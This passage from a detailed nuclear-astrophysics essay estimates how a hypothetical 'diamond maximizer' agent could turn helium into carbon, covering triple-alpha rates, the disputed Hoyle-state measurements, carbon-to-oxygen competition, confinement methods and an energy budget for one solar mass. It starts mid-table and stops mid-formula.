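| 1.5 × 10⁸ | 26 | 770,000 years | 7,700 years | 77 years |
| 2 × 10⁸ | 19 | 1,200 years | 12 years | 43 days |
| 3 × 10⁸ | 12 | 2.6 years | 9.5 days | 2.3 hours |
| 5 × 10⁸ | 5.8 | 12 days | 3 hours | 1.8 minutes |
| 1.0 × 10⁹ | 1.4 | 1.2 days | 17 minutes | 10 seconds |

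Doubling the temperature from 10⁸ to 2 × 10⁸ kelvin cuts the time needed to fuse helium into carbon by a factor of 450 million. Density matters less, but making the helium ten times denser speeds up the burning a hundredfold, because each alpha particle has to fuse with two others to make carbon. An agent that could choose its conditions would have little reason to burn helium at 10⁸ kelvin.

Real burning slows down as the helium runs out. At constant temperature and total density, using up half of the helium takes 1.5 times as long as the table shows, 90 percent takes about 50 times as long, and 99 percent about 5,000 times. Long before then, much of the remaining helium would combine with carbon to make oxygen instead.

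Electrons gather around nuclei and partly cancel the repulsion between them, which makes fusion easier. By a simple estimate, this effect, known as screening, shortens the time at 10⁸ kelvin and 10⁴ grams per cubic centimetre by about a quarter. At ten times that density and the same temperature, it cuts the time roughly in half.

The dependence on density also explains why the Big Bang made helium but almost no carbon. At about 10⁹ kelvin, the young universe was hot enough to burn helium, but ordinary matter was already very thin. Scaling back from today's average gives a density of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ grams per cubic centimetre, with helium making up a quarter of the mass. At that density, the triple-alpha process would have needed about a hundred trillion years, but the universe cooled within minutes.

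### The dispute over the radiative width

Of the quantities in the formula, the radiative width is the hardest to pin down. Nobody can measure it directly. Physicists multiply three other measurements:

Γ = (fraction of Hoyle states that become stable carbon) ÷ (fraction that decay by emitting an electron-positron pair) × (width for that pair emission)

The fraction that become stable carbon was long thought to be the best known of the three. Experiments between 1961 and 1976 led to a recommended value of (4.16 ± 0.11) × 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,400. Some counted the surviving carbon nuclei, and others looked for the gamma rays.

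In 2020 Kibédi and colleagues reported a much higher value of (6.2 ± 0.6) × 10⁻⁴, or one in about 1,600. They fired protons at a thin carbon target for 12 days at the University of Oslo's cyclotron and excited the Hoyle state 278 million times. They detected the scattered proton and both gamma rays in 217 cases. Their result raised the radiative width to 0.0051 eV, 34 percent above the accepted value. They also argued that the calibration data in the older experiment most like theirs were inconsistent by a factor of two.

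Teams led by Tsumura, Dell'Aquila and Rana soon repeated the measurement and found values close to the old one. So did Luo and colleagues, whose *Radiative decay branching ratio of the Hoyle state* (2023) suggested excluding the 2020 result from further consideration.

Paulsen and colleagues made a new measurement at Oslo with detectors that separate gamma-ray energies more sharply. They also reanalysed the data behind the 2020 result, which several of them had helped to collect, and found the main error. A detector absorbs the full energy of some gamma rays, which form a narrow peak, and only part of the energy of others, which form a smooth background that extends under the peak. The 2020 analysis counted everything in a window around the peak, including some of this background, but corrected for missed gamma rays using an efficiency that applied to the peak alone. This made the fraction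 too high. With the error fixed, the same data gave 4.6 instead of 6.2.

Sakanashi, Kawabata and colleagues (2025), in *Precise measurement of the γ-decay probability of the Hoyle state*, combined the two traditional methods. At a laboratory in Romania, they fired alpha particles at carbon and counted an event only if they detected the scattered alpha particle, the surviving carbon nucleus and a gamma ray together. Alpha particles from a Hoyle state that breaks up can look like a carbon nucleus in the detector, but they come without a gamma ray, so requiring one removed most false events. They measured a gamma-decay probability of (4.00 ± 0.22 ± 0.18) × 10⁻⁴, where the first error is statistical and the second is systematic. Adding the rare decays to an electron-positron pair brings the total to 4.07 × 10⁻⁴.

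| Measurement | What it detected | Fraction that becomes stable carbon (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended value, from 1961–1976 data | carbon nuclei or gamma rays | 4.16 ± 0.11 |
| Kibédi and colleagues | gamma rays | 6.2 ± 0.6 |
| Same data, reanalysed by Paulsen and colleagues | gamma rays | 4.6 ± 0.6 |
| Tsumura and colleagues | carbon nuclei | 4.3 ± 0.8 |
| Luo and colleagues | carbon nuclei | 4.0 ± 0.3 |
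| Dell'Aquila and colleagues | carbon nuclei | 4.2 ± 0.6 |
| Rana and colleagues | carbon nuclei and gamma rays, separately | 4.04 ± 0.30 |
| Paulsen and colleagues, new data | gamma rays | 4.1 ± 0.4 |
| Sakanashi and colleagues | carbon nuclei and gamma rays, together | 4.07 ± 0.28 |

In one other recent experiment, Cardella and colleagues counted only events that produced four signals at once and found a probability about 4.5 times the recommended value. Sakanashi and colleagues think unrelated particles arriving at the same moment probably inflated this result.

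The dispute now looks settled in favour of the old value. Gontcharov and colleagues left out the original 2020 figure and averaged the other measurements to get (4.01 ± 0.19) × 10⁻⁴. Their radiative width of 0.00329 eV has an error of about 8 percent, the largest part of which comes from the fraction of decays that emit a pair. This width is lower than the previously recommended 0.00381 eV, mainly because they used a newer value for the pair fraction. Using the older width would shorten every time in the table by 14 percent.

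None of this would much change a diamond maximizer's schedule. Even the 2020 width would shorten the times by only about a third, and at 10⁸ kelvin the agent could get the same effect by raising the temperature 1 percent. The width matters more to the balance between carbon and oxygen, because it affects only the reaction that makes carbon.

### A possible second state

Some physicists have proposed that carbon-12 has another excited state, slightly below the Hoyle state, that would let helium burn at lower temperatures. The idea comes from the Efimov effect, in which three particles attract one another even though no two of them can bind together. Experiments have confirmed the effect in ultracold atomic gases but not in nuclei.

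In the proposed state of carbon-12, three alpha particles are arranged so that every pair has the energy of beryllium-8. The state would be 7.458 MeV above the ground state and 0.18 MeV above three separate alpha particles, compared with 0.38 MeV for the Hoyle state. Far more collisions in a cool gas would therefore have enough energy to reach it than to reach the Hoyle state.

*Triple α Resonances in the Decay of Hot Nuclear Systems* (2019) reported a possible sign of the state in collisions between heavy nuclei and called for experiments with better resolution. Bishop and colleagues then searched two sets of data on radioactive nuclei that decay to excited carbon-12, one of alpha particles and the other of gamma rays, and found no sign of the state in either. They concluded that if the state exists, these decays produce it less than 0.7 percent as often as the Hoyle state.

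They also had an argument from astronomy. They calculated that the extra state would make helium burn about 40,000 times faster at 5 × 10⁷ kelvin. Stars would then start burning helium too early to become red giants. Since red giants are common, a state with these properties probably does not exist.

Baishya and colleagues revived the question in 2025 with a sharper measurement. They collided carbon nuclei with each other in Mumbai and reconstructed the energies of the alpha particles that came out. Among about 221,000 decays of the Hoyle state, they found 21 in which all three pairs of alpha particles had roughly the energy of beryllium-8. They describe this as an observation of the Efimov state.

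The evidence is weaker than that description suggests. The researchers' main numerical result is an upper limit of 0.014 percent on the ratio of the state's width for decay into alpha particles to the Hoyle state's. They reached it by treating all 21 events as possible signals, without subtracting a background. Their own calculation of alpha particles tunneling out of the state gives a ratio of only about 10⁻⁸, unless the state is nearly four times as large as the Hoyle state.

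The astronomical problem also remains. Using a width based on the 21 events, they calculated a low-temperature rate more than a million times the standard one and about a hundred times the limit set by red giants. They suggest that the true width may be smaller, or that other processes in stars could relax the limit. Separately, Sakanashi and colleagues object that if an Efimov state explained Cardella's high result, other experiments should have seen the same excess of gamma rays.

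The state is therefore unconfirmed and, on present evidence, unlikely to exist. If it did, an agent could burn helium at a lower temperature, perhaps 5 × 10⁷ kelvin. The typical thermal energy at that temperature is still 4.3 keV, almost 600 times the energy that holds an atom in a diamond.

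## Stopping the burning at carbon

At the temperatures where the triple-alpha process makes carbon, a carbon-12 nucleus can also capture another alpha particle and become oxygen-16, which cannot be part of a diamond. A diamond maximizer would therefore have to stop the burning in time, or choose conditions in which carbon forms much faster than it turns into oxygen.

### Carbon on the way to iron

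Fusion tends to continue past carbon because heavier nuclei, up to about iron, have more binding energy per nucleon.

| Nucleus | Binding energy per nucleon (MeV) | Energy released per nucleon, starting from helium (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Helium-4 | 7.07 | 0 |
| Carbon-12 | 7.68 | 0.61 |
| Oxygen-16 | 7.98 | 0.90 |
| Iron-56 | 8.79 | 1.7 |

Turning carbon into iron would release another 1.1 MeV per nucleon, nearly twice as much as turning helium into carbon. But it would leave no carbon, and the agent would gain little extra energy, because turning hydrogen into carbon already releases about 87 percent of the energy released by turning it into iron.

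### How carbon becomes oxygen

The first step past carbon is

carbon-12 + helium-4 → oxygen-16 + gamma ray

Fusing carbon-12 with helium-4 to make oxygen-16 releases 7.16 MeV, almost the same as the triple-alpha process. At 2 × 10⁸ kelvin, most of these reactions happen in collisions of around 300 keV, about 17 times the typical thermal energy. Faster nuclei tunnel through the electrical repulsion more easily but are rarer, and the two effects balance near that energy.

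Even then the reaction is extremely unlikely. Physicists express the chance of a reaction as a cross-section, the effective target area of a nucleus, measured in barns (10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). deBoer (2024), in *The 12C(α,γ)16O reaction at astrophysical energies*, puts the cross-section at 300 keV at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ barn. An accelerator firing 100 microamperes of helium ions at a target with 10¹⁸ carbon atoms per square centimetre would produce one reaction every two and a half years, far too few to pick out from background radiation.

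Xin, Nomoto and Zhao (2025) report in *The Impact of 12C(α,γ)16O Reaction on the Presupernova Evolution and Supernova Explodability* that direct measurements of the oxygen reaction stop at 891 keV. The two nuclei are about seven million times less likely to tunnel through their repulsion at 300 keV than at 891 keV, so physicists have to extrapolate a long way. DeBoer, Görres and colleagues (2017) explain in *The 12C(α,γ)16O reaction and its implications for stellar helium burning* that the reaction depends on several broad, overlapping resonances that can strengthen or cancel one another. The triple-alpha process, by contrast, depends mainly on one narrow resonance, the Hoyle state.

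Physicists can also run the reaction backwards by splitting oxygen with gamma rays. According to Haverson, Smith and colleagues (2025), detectors can now measure this reverse reaction, but five decades of measurements have still not settled the carbon-to-oxygen ratio accurately enough for models of stars.

### The disputed rate

Researchers usually compare estimates of the rate through the S-factor at 300 keV. The 2017 review by deBoer and colleagues gave 140 ± 21 keV barn. Mukhamedzhanov (2026), in *Nuclear Constraints on 12C(α,γ)16O and Their Impact on Black-Hole Mass Predictions*, argues for a lower value. Oxygen-16 has two excited states, at 6.92 and 7.12 MeV, that lie just below the energy of a separate carbon nucleus and alpha particle and strongly affect the reaction at low energies. Physicists infer their influence from experiments in which a lithium-6 nucleus passes an alpha particle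 to carbon, which requires knowing how the alpha particle is attached inside the lithium. A newer calculation of that attachment reduces the estimated contribution of the two states by about a quarter.

A second paper, *Carbon-Reaction Constraints on Stellar Evolution* (Mukhamedzhanov, 2026), uses 118 ± 17 keV barn. The lower value is not settled, because a different method based on how alpha particles scatter off carbon gives a constant for the 6.92 MeV state that is more than twice as large. Mukhamedzhanov considers the scattering data too uncertain to rely on. *Nucleosynthesis of Pop III and Fe-enriched Pop II Pair-Instability Supernovae* (Xin, Nomoto and colleagues, 2026) uses 165 keV barn and cites a recent precise measurement in support.

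Some astronomers have tried to infer the rate from the masses of black holes, since the amount of carbon left in a massive star affects how the star dies. Two such studies give values from 150 to 450 keV barn. Mukhamedzhanov objects that the result depends on assumptions about winds, rotation and mergers, which seems a good reason to give the nuclear data more weight. The nuclear estimates in current use fall between roughly 120 and 165 keV barn.

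### What favours carbon

Making a carbon nucleus takes three helium nuclei, while destroying one takes a single helium nucleus. deBoer and colleagues express this competition as an equation. With helium and carbon as fractions Y and C of the total mass, it becomes

dC/dt = aρ²Y³ − bρYC

Here ρ is the density, and a and b depend only on temperature. The first term is the production of carbon and the second is its destruction. Dividing one by the other gives

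production / destruction = (a/b) × ρY² / C

High density therefore favours carbon. Plentiful helium favours it even more strongly, because Y is squared. Existing carbon has the opposite effect, so it helps to remove carbon early.

Most of the carbon loss happens at the end of the burning, when there is little helium and a lot of carbon. Each gram of helium that carbon captures turns three grams of carbon into four grams of oxygen. At 2 × 10⁸ kelvin and 10⁴ grams per cubic centimetre, carbon is destroyed faster than it is made once helium falls below about 7 percent of the mass. At a tenth of that density, the threshold is about 19 percent.

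At 10⁸ kelvin, the triple-alpha rate rises as the 41st power of the temperature and the rate of the oxygen reaction as about the 21st, so heating the gas favours carbon over oxygen. The exponents become equal between 2 and 2.5 × 10⁸ kelvin, and above that further heating favours oxygen.

The next table shows how much carbon would remain if helium burned completely at constant temperature and density. These figures come from integrating the equation above, with an S-factor of 118 keV barn and the triple-alpha width of 0.00329 eV. The temperature dependence of the oxygen reaction follows the older Caughlan–Fowler formula. The calculation leaves out screening and the conversion of oxygen into neon.

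| Temperature (K) | Exponent, triple-alpha | Exponent, carbon to oxygen | Carbon left at 10³ g/cm³ | At 10⁴ g/cm³ | At 10⁵ g/cm³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10⁸ | 41 | 21 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 1.5 × 10⁸ | 26 | 19 | 7% | 58% | 85% |
| 2 × 10⁸ | 19 | 17 | 41% | 77% | 92% |
| 3 × 10⁸ | 12 | 14 | 38% | 76% | 92% |

Slow, cool burning is the worst choice for a diamond maximizer, because at 10⁸ kelvin it would leave almost no carbon. At 2 × 10⁸ kelvin, each tenfold increase in density cuts the amount of oxygen to between a third and two-fifths of its previous value.

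The disputed rate also matters less at high density. At 2 × 10⁸ kelvin, raising the S-factor from 118 to 165 keV barn would lower the carbon share from 41 to about 34 percent at 10³ grams per cubic centimetre, but only from 92 to 91 percent at 10⁵.

The agent could get more carbon from its helium by stopping the burn early. At 2 × 10⁸ kelvin and 10⁴ grams per cubic centimetre, if it stopped with a fifth of the helium left, about 98 percent of the burned helium would have become carbon and 2 percent oxygen. The agent could then separate out the carbon and put the unburned helium into the next batch. Even at 10³ grams per cubic centimetre, stopping halfway would turn 96 percent of the burned helium into carbon.

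Stopping early would also avoid the slow final stage of the burning. The gas would not have to cool much to stop reacting, because near 2 × 10⁸ kelvin, a 10 percent drop in temperature slows both reactions by a factor of six or seven.

### How much carbon stars leave

Stars burn helium under conditions that are far from ideal for carbon. According to deBoer and colleagues, the core of a massive star is typically at 2 × 10⁸ kelvin and only 10³ grams per cubic centimetre, and it burns helium for about a million years, until almost none is left. Recent models give the following amounts of carbon at the centre when the helium is gone:

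| Model | Carbon-to-oxygen rate | Carbon (percent of mass) |
|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues, 2025, 20 solar masses | 0.37 times the adopted rate | 51 |
| Same star | 2.69 times the adopted rate | 2 |
| Same study, 28 solar masses | 0.72 times the adopted rate | 26 |
| Same star | adopted rate | 18 |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026, 130 to 300 solar masses | 0.72 times the adopted rate | 11–14 |
| Same range of stars | adopted rate | 5–8 |
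| Same range of stars | 1.39 times the adopted rate | 2–3 |

The multipliers of 0.37 and 2.69 are three standard deviations from the adopted rate, so the carbon yields of 51 and 2 percent are extremes. Even the most favourable model turns about half of the helium into something other than carbon. The 2026 models describe very massive stars from the early universe, in which helium burning ends at nearly 4 × 10⁸ kelvin and a density of only about 700 grams per cubic centimetre. The low carbon content of these stars fits the equation.

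Other models fall within the same range. Mukhamedzhanov's 20-solar-mass star is about 25 percent carbon at its centre after helium burning. In *The advanced evolution of massive stars*, Dumont, Bonhomme and colleagues (2025) replaced a rate from 2002 with the lower one from the 2017 review, which raised the carbon-to-oxygen ratio in stars of 15 to 20 solar masses from about 0.55 to 0.65. If those are ratios by mass, carbon rose from roughly 35 to 39 percent. In models of smaller stars, *Toward a Comprehensive Grid of Cepheid Models with MESA II* (2026) finds that switching between two older rates changes the ratio by 0.1 to 0.2.

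Nuclear physics explains only some of the differences. The results of Xin and colleagues in 2025 lie between those of two other widely used computer codes, and *The Impact of the New 59Fe Decay Rates on 60Fe and 26Al* (2026) reports the same pattern. This is partly because the codes differ in how they handle convection, the churning of gas inside the star. Convection can carry fresh helium into the core late in the burning, when the helium mostly turns carbon into oxygen.

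Kawashimo, Nishimura and Suwa (2026), in *helium-burning reactions in pair-instability supernovae*, tested the competition between the two reactions more directly by running 10,000 models of a star that began with 100 solar masses. They varied both rates by up to a factor of two, independently at each temperature. The final carbon-to-oxygen ratio followed the ratio of the two rates most closely at 2.5 × 10⁸ kelvin. This supports the role of a/b in the equation, although that temperature depends on how such stars burn their helium.

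Helium burning stops early in some stars. Late in the life of smaller stars, helium burns in brief flashes in a shell around the core. deBoer and colleagues report that the shell then contains 20 to 45 percent carbon and about 20 percent oxygen, and that most of the rest is still helium. A diamond maximizer would want to interrupt the burning in much the same way, but at higher density.

### When carbon starts to burn

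Carbon nuclei can also fuse with each other, which sets an upper limit on the temperature. This happens in stars above about 5 × 10⁸ kelvin, and Dumont and colleagues put the start at 6 to 8 × 10⁸. Two carbon-12 nuclei briefly form an excited magnesium-24 nucleus, which usually breaks up in one of two ways:

- neon-20 and an alpha particle, releasing 4.62 MeV
- sodium-23 and a proton, releasing 2.24 MeV

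A third outcome, magnesium-23 and a neutron, absorbs 2.62 MeV and is much rarer. The freed alpha particles and protons can then destroy more carbon.

The rate of carbon fusion rises steeply with temperature. With the median rates that Mukhamedzhanov uses, pure carbon at 10⁵ grams per cubic centimetre would last about a century at 8 × 10⁸ kelvin but less than three hours at 1.3 × 10⁹. Other recent estimates of the rate at 8 × 10⁸ kelvin are up to 17 times lower, so the temperature limit is only approximate.

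An agent that wanted carbon would have reason to burn helium well below the temperature at which carbon ignites. At 5 × 10⁸ kelvin, helium burning is already about ten times less favourable to carbon than at 2 × 10⁸. The ignition temperature matters more after the helium is gone, because the agent must then keep the carbon from getting that hot. In stars of more than about seven solar masses, the core contracts and heats until the carbon ignites. Smaller stars never reach that temperature, and their carbon survives in white dwarfs.

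### Turning oxygen back into carbon

Making too much oxygen would not lower the carbon ceiling, because the nucleons are still there. Four oxygen-16 nuclei contain the nucleons of sixteen alpha particles, enough for five carbon-12 nuclei with one alpha particle left over. On a large scale, every three oxygen nuclei could become four carbon nuclei:

1. Gamma rays split three oxygen nuclei into three carbon nuclei and three alpha particles. This takes 3 × 7.16 = 21.5 MeV.
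2. The three alpha particles fuse into a fourth carbon nucleus, which releases 7.27 MeV.

Converting oxygen back to carbon takes a net 14.2 MeV for 48 nucleons, or about 0.3 MeV per nucleon. The same nucleons release exactly that much energy when they go from carbon to oxygen, so with perfect equipment the agent would lose no energy by making oxygen and converting it back. For comparison, turning hydrogen into carbon releases about 7.3 MeV per nucleon.

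Real equipment would waste much of the energy. Most gamma rays of this energy interact with electrons or create electron-positron pairs instead of splitting a nucleus. If only 6 percent of their energy went into splitting oxygen, the first step would use as much energy as fusing the same nucleons from hydrogen into carbon had released. The agent would also have to remove the new carbon quickly, because a gamma ray needs only slightly more energy to break carbon into three alpha particles (7.27 MeV) than to split oxygen (7.16 MeV). Preventing oxygen from forming is therefore likely to take much less energy than converting it afterwards.

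Heavier elements cost more to convert, even without any waste:

| Starting nucleus | Least cost per nucleon (MeV) | Least cost per carbon atom (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-16 | 0.30 | 3.6 |
| Neon-20 | 0.35 | 4.2 |
| Magnesium-24 | 0.58 | 7.0 |
| Silicon-28 | 0.77 | 9.2 |
| Iron-56 | 1.08 | 13.0 |

Iron-56 is harder to convert because its nucleus has 30 neutrons but only 26 protons, while carbon-12 has six of each. Some of the neutrons would have to become protons, which free neutrons do on their own with a half-life of about ten minutes. The agent would face these difficulties even if it never made any oxygen, because the Sun already contains oxygen, neon, iron and other heavy elements.

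## Whether the burning needs a star

A diamond maximizer would need nuclear reactions to make more carbon, because chemical reactions cannot create carbon atoms. The reactions that turn hydrogen and helium into carbon take place in stars, but the maximizer might not need a star if something else could keep helium hot and dense for long enough.

### Confining the helium

Hot gas expands and cools unless something holds it together. In stars, gravity does this. Fusion laboratories use two main methods. In magnetic confinement, magnetic fields keep a thin plasma (a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons) away from the walls of the machine, which is usually a ring-shaped device called a tokamak. In inertial confinement, lasers crush a small pellet so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart. Kim Budil, director of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, called laser fusion "hot and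 fast" and magnetic fusion "low and slow" at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026).

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain as measured against the Lawson criteria* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) collects the densities and confinement times of fusion experiments. The table compares some of them with the time that pure helium would take to burn at the same density. The burn time comes from the triple-alpha rate formula at 10⁹ kelvin, where the process runs at nearly its maximum rate. These machines use deuterium and tritium, two heavy isotopes of hydrogen that fuse far more easily than helium.

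| Device or body | Nuclei per cubic metre | Confinement time | Time to burn helium at 10⁹ K |
|---|---|---|---|
| JET tokamak, 2023 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.23 seconds | 9 × 10²¹ years |
| SPARC tokamak, projected | 4 × 10²⁰ | 0.77 seconds | 5 × 10²⁰ years |
| ITER tokamak, projected | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3.7 seconds | 8 × 10²¹ years |
| National Ignition Facility (NIF), 2021 | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 8.9 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds | 110 days |
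| Core of a massive star | 1.5 × 10³² | about a million years | 1.2 days |

For a tokamak, the confinement time is how long the plasma takes to lose its heat. For NIF, Livermore's laser, it is how long the fuel stays compressed, and for the star it is how long helium burning lasts. The star's core is actually at about 2 × 10⁸ kelvin, where helium takes about 1,200 years to burn, but the star has far more time than that. The rate formulas in *Powerful explosions from the collapse of rotating supermassive stars* (2024) and *Frontiers in Nuclear Astrophysics* (2016) give burning times about a tenth shorter, which doesn't affect the comparison.

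A tokamak can run for much longer than its confinement time because heaters keep replacing the energy that the plasma loses. *EAST建成运行20周年 等离子体运行次数超过16万次* (帅 and 褚, 2026) lists a run of 1,066 seconds among the milestones of the Chinese tokamak EAST. For an EAST run in 2018, Wurzel and Hsu give a confinement time of 0.045 seconds.

Longer runs would not be enough. At ITER's planned density, helium would take about 500 billion times the age of the universe to burn. Helium burning slows a hundredfold for every tenfold drop in density, and ITER's plasma will be less than a trillionth as dense as the core of a massive star. Even hydrogen would take more than a trillion years to burn by the CNO cycle at that density and 10⁸ kelvin.

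NIF gets within a factor of ten of the star's density, but it would have to hold the fuel about 10¹⁷ times longer to burn helium. Its recent progress has been in energy yield. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports a record yield of 8.6 megajoules in April 2025, from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, and plans an upgrade that could raise yields above 30 megajoules. Higher yields don't lengthen confinement, because fuel that burns more strongly flies apart sooner. The record shot made about 20 micrograms of helium. NIF's ignition capsules are diamond shells weighing a few milligrams, so each shot destroys far more diamond than could be made from the helium it produces.

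### Holding in the radiation

Hot helium also loses energy as light. At 10⁹ kelvin, electrons give off X-rays as they pass close to nuclei. If these X-rays could escape, they would carry away about 10¹³ times as much power as the triple-alpha process supplies, even at 10⁵ grams per cubic centimetre. Fusion can therefore keep helium hot only if there is enough gas to trap the radiation. *Stellar Evolution Constraints on the Triple-Alpha Reaction Rate* (2011) uses a related condition for stars, defining ignition as the point when a layer of helium produces heat as fast as heat leaks out.

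Trapped radiation pushes outward with a pressure of

P = aT⁴/3

where a is the radiation constant, 7.57 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per cubic metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 10⁹ kelvin the pressure is 2.5 × 10²⁰ pascals, or 2.5 million billion atmospheres, and the gas adds its own pressure to this.

No existing magnet comes close to containing the radiation pressure. *China completes world's largest fusion magnet, clearing key hurdle for 'artificial sun'* (Li and Tao, 2026) describes a 582-ton coil, one of sixteen that will together produce a field of 6.5 tesla at the centre of a plasma. A field of strength B can hold back a pressure of B²/2μ₀, where μ₀ is the magnetic constant. A 6.5-tesla field can therefore hold back 17 million pascals, which is too little by a factor of 15 trillion. Matching the radiation pressure would take about 25 million tesla, a strength known only around neutron stars.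 NIF's 2021 shot reached 5.6 × 10¹⁶ pascals, which is too little by a factor of about 4,500.

Cooler helium is easier to hold, because the radiation pressure falls as the fourth power of the temperature. At 2 × 10⁸ kelvin the pressure is 4 × 10¹⁷ pascals, which a magnetic field of a million tesla could balance. But the field would have to last for centuries, unless the helium were much denser than in a massive star.

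Inertial confinement would work better on a larger scale, since a bigger ball of gas takes longer to fly apart. At 10⁹ kelvin and 10⁶ grams per cubic centimetre, helium burns in about a tenth of a second. It would expand at more than 3,000 kilometres per second, so to burn before it flew apart, the ball would need a radius of around 350 kilometres and a mass of about 30 Earths. A denser ball could be much smaller, but something would have to compress it first.

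Gravity can confine the fuel without walls or lasers, and it grows stronger as the agent adds mass. A ball of pure helium with about 0.3 times the mass of the Sun can ignite under its own weight. The agent could also burn helium on the surface of a white dwarf, where high density partly compensates for low temperature. *Triple-α reaction rates below T_9=3 by a non-adiabatic three-body model* (2024) calculates the density at which helium ignites on white dwarfs that draw gas from a companion star, and finds that this density hardly changes between 10⁷ and 5 × 10⁷ kelvin. Neutron stars have even stronger gravity, but lifting the carbon off one would take nearly 200 MeV per nucleon, about 25 times the energy the agent gains by fusing hydrogen into carbon.

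### Beams and beryllium

An accelerator can give alpha particles enough energy to fuse without heating a large body of gas. But a beam fired into helium at the energies of stellar burning would only make beryllium-8, which breaks up almost at once, so the agent would need a target of heavier nuclei.

Most of the beam's energy would still be wasted. An alpha particle of a few MeV knocks electrons loose from the atoms it passes, losing a little energy each time, and stops within a few hundredths of a millimetre of solid matter. In beryllium, one of the best targets, only about one alpha particle in 15,000 fuses with a nucleus before it stops. At 5.5 MeV per particle, making each carbon nucleus takes about 80,000 MeV, more than 900 times the energy the agent would gain by making one from hydrogen.

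Existing beams also carry very little current. *Nuclear Physics Midterm Plan at LNGS* (Buompane, Cavanna and colleagues, 2025) describes an accelerator under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy that delivers up to 0.5 milliamperes of helium. If every ion made a carbon nucleus, the machine would produce about two grams of carbon a year.

The reaction in beryllium is

beryllium-9 + helium-4 → carbon-12 + neutron

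and releases 5.70 MeV. James Chadwick used it to discover the neutron in 1932. Many laboratory neutron sources still run on it, using a mixture of beryllium and a radioactive element, such as americium, that emits alpha particles. These sources make carbon at room temperature, so carbon production in itself does not need a star.

But the reaction uses up one beryllium nucleus for every carbon nucleus it makes, and beryllium is extremely rare. The Sun's surface has about one beryllium atom for every 12 million carbon atoms, and stars destroy beryllium in their hot interiors. Converting all of it would raise the supply of carbon by less than one part in ten million.

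### Help from neutrons and protons

The agent could avoid the shortage by making beryllium-9 out of helium as it went along:

1. Two alpha particles and a neutron combine into beryllium-9, releasing 1.57 MeV.
2. The beryllium-9 captures a third alpha particle and becomes carbon-12, releasing 5.70 MeV and a neutron.

The process releases the neutron again at the end, so it uses up only helium and yields the same 7.27 MeV as the triple-alpha process. It happens in nature in the hot, neutron-rich wind that a young neutron star drives off after a supernova. Beard, Austin and Cyburt (2017), in *Enhancement of the Triple Alpha Rate in a Hot Dense Medium*, note that in models of this wind, most of the carbon usually forms this way.

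A few free neutrons could greatly increase carbon production, because the state through which beryllium-9 forms takes less energy to reach than the Hoyle state and radiates more than a hundred times faster. By a rough estimate, one free neutron for every 10,000 alpha particles would double carbon production at 10⁹ kelvin and 10⁴ grams per cubic centimetre. But free neutrons soon decay, and other nuclei absorb some of them, so the agent would have to keep making more.

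This route could work on a large scale because it runs on helium, but it would still need confinement. Even with as many neutrons as alpha particles, helium at ITER's density would take nearly 10¹⁸ years to burn. Magnetic fields also cannot hold neutrons, because neutrons have no electric charge.

Neutrons might also speed up the triple-alpha process directly. Nearly every nucleus in the Hoyle state breaks up before it can radiate its energy, but a passing neutron, proton or alpha particle could carry that energy away instead. Beard and colleagues calculated that neutrons at a density of 10⁶ grams per cubic centimetre would add about 115 times the normal rate at 10⁹ kelvin, uncertain by a factor of three. They had no measurements of the most important reactions and used a statistical model, which they acknowledged might not suit a nucleus as light as carbon.

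Bishop, Parker and colleagues tested the prediction in *Neutron-upscattering enhancement of the triple-alpha process* (2022). The Hoyle state is too short-lived to serve as a target, so they measured the reverse reaction, in which a neutron hits ordinary carbon and raises it to the Hoyle state. They fired neutrons of 7.2 to 10 MeV into carbon dioxide gas and looked for the tracks of the three alpha particles released when the state breaks up. They then calculated the effect on carbon production from a general relation between the rates of a reaction and its reverse.

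The reaction was much rarer than the model had predicted just above the lowest energy at which it can happen. Bishop and colleagues concluded that the real enhancement at low temperatures is of order one, whereas the model had given values above 100. The largest enhancement was 46, at 7 × 10⁹ kelvin, but at that temperature gamma rays quickly break carbon nuclei apart.

Protons also need high densities to speed up the process much. According to a formula in *Effects of Hoyle state de-excitation on νp-process nucleosynthesis and Galactic chemical evolution* (2023), protons at 10⁶ grams per cubic centimetre would speed it up by 44 percent at 10⁹ kelvin. At 10⁴ grams per cubic centimetre the gain would be less than half a percent, and the protons would start turning the new carbon into nitrogen. Neutrons and protons aren't used up when they carry energy away, but at ordinary stellar densities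 they speed up the process too little to matter to the agent.

Even with these reactions, a diamond maximizer would have to confine a large amount of hot, dense helium, and gravity is the only known way to do that. With present-day physics, it would therefore probably use stars, or star-like bodies it built. This claim is weaker than the one about nuclear reactions, because a better way to confine helium would not break any known law.

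### The energy account for one solar mass

Making one carbon nucleus from hydrogen releases about 87 MeV in all. The next table totals the energy for a solar mass of gas. Its figures for energy used or lost are minimums, except for the neutrino loss, which assumes all the hydrogen burns through the CNO cycle.

| Step | Energy gained or spent (joules) |
|---|---|
| Fusing the hydrogen into carbon | +1.02 × 10⁴⁵ |
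| Fusing the original helium into carbon | +2.9 × 10⁴³ |
| Energy lost to neutrinos | −6 × 10⁴³ |
| Heating the helium to 2 × 10⁸ K | −4 × 10⁴² |
| Turning oxygen and heavier elements into carbon | −1 × 10⁴² |
| Lifting the gas out of the Sun | −4 × 10⁴¹ |

The agent would be left with almost 10⁴⁵ joules, as much as the Sun radiates in 80 billion years at its present brightness. Even if the last three steps each took a hundred times the energy shown, they would use only about half of this surplus. The agent could also recover some of the energy used to heat the gas when the gas cooled. The conversion therefore yields much more energy than it uses, provided that the agent can capture and use part of what the hydrogen releases.

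### How fast the heat can escape

Most of this energy has to leave as radiation, which pushes on the gas as it goes. At the Eddington luminosity, the outward push on a body's gas balances its gravity. A body that shines much more brightly than this blows away its outer layers. For a body of mass M, the limit is

L = 4πGMc/κ

where G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light and κ is the opacity, the effective area that a kilogram of gas presents to the radiation. If turning a kilogram of gas into carbon releases ε joules, the shortest time for the whole body is

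t = εM/L = εκ/(4πGc)

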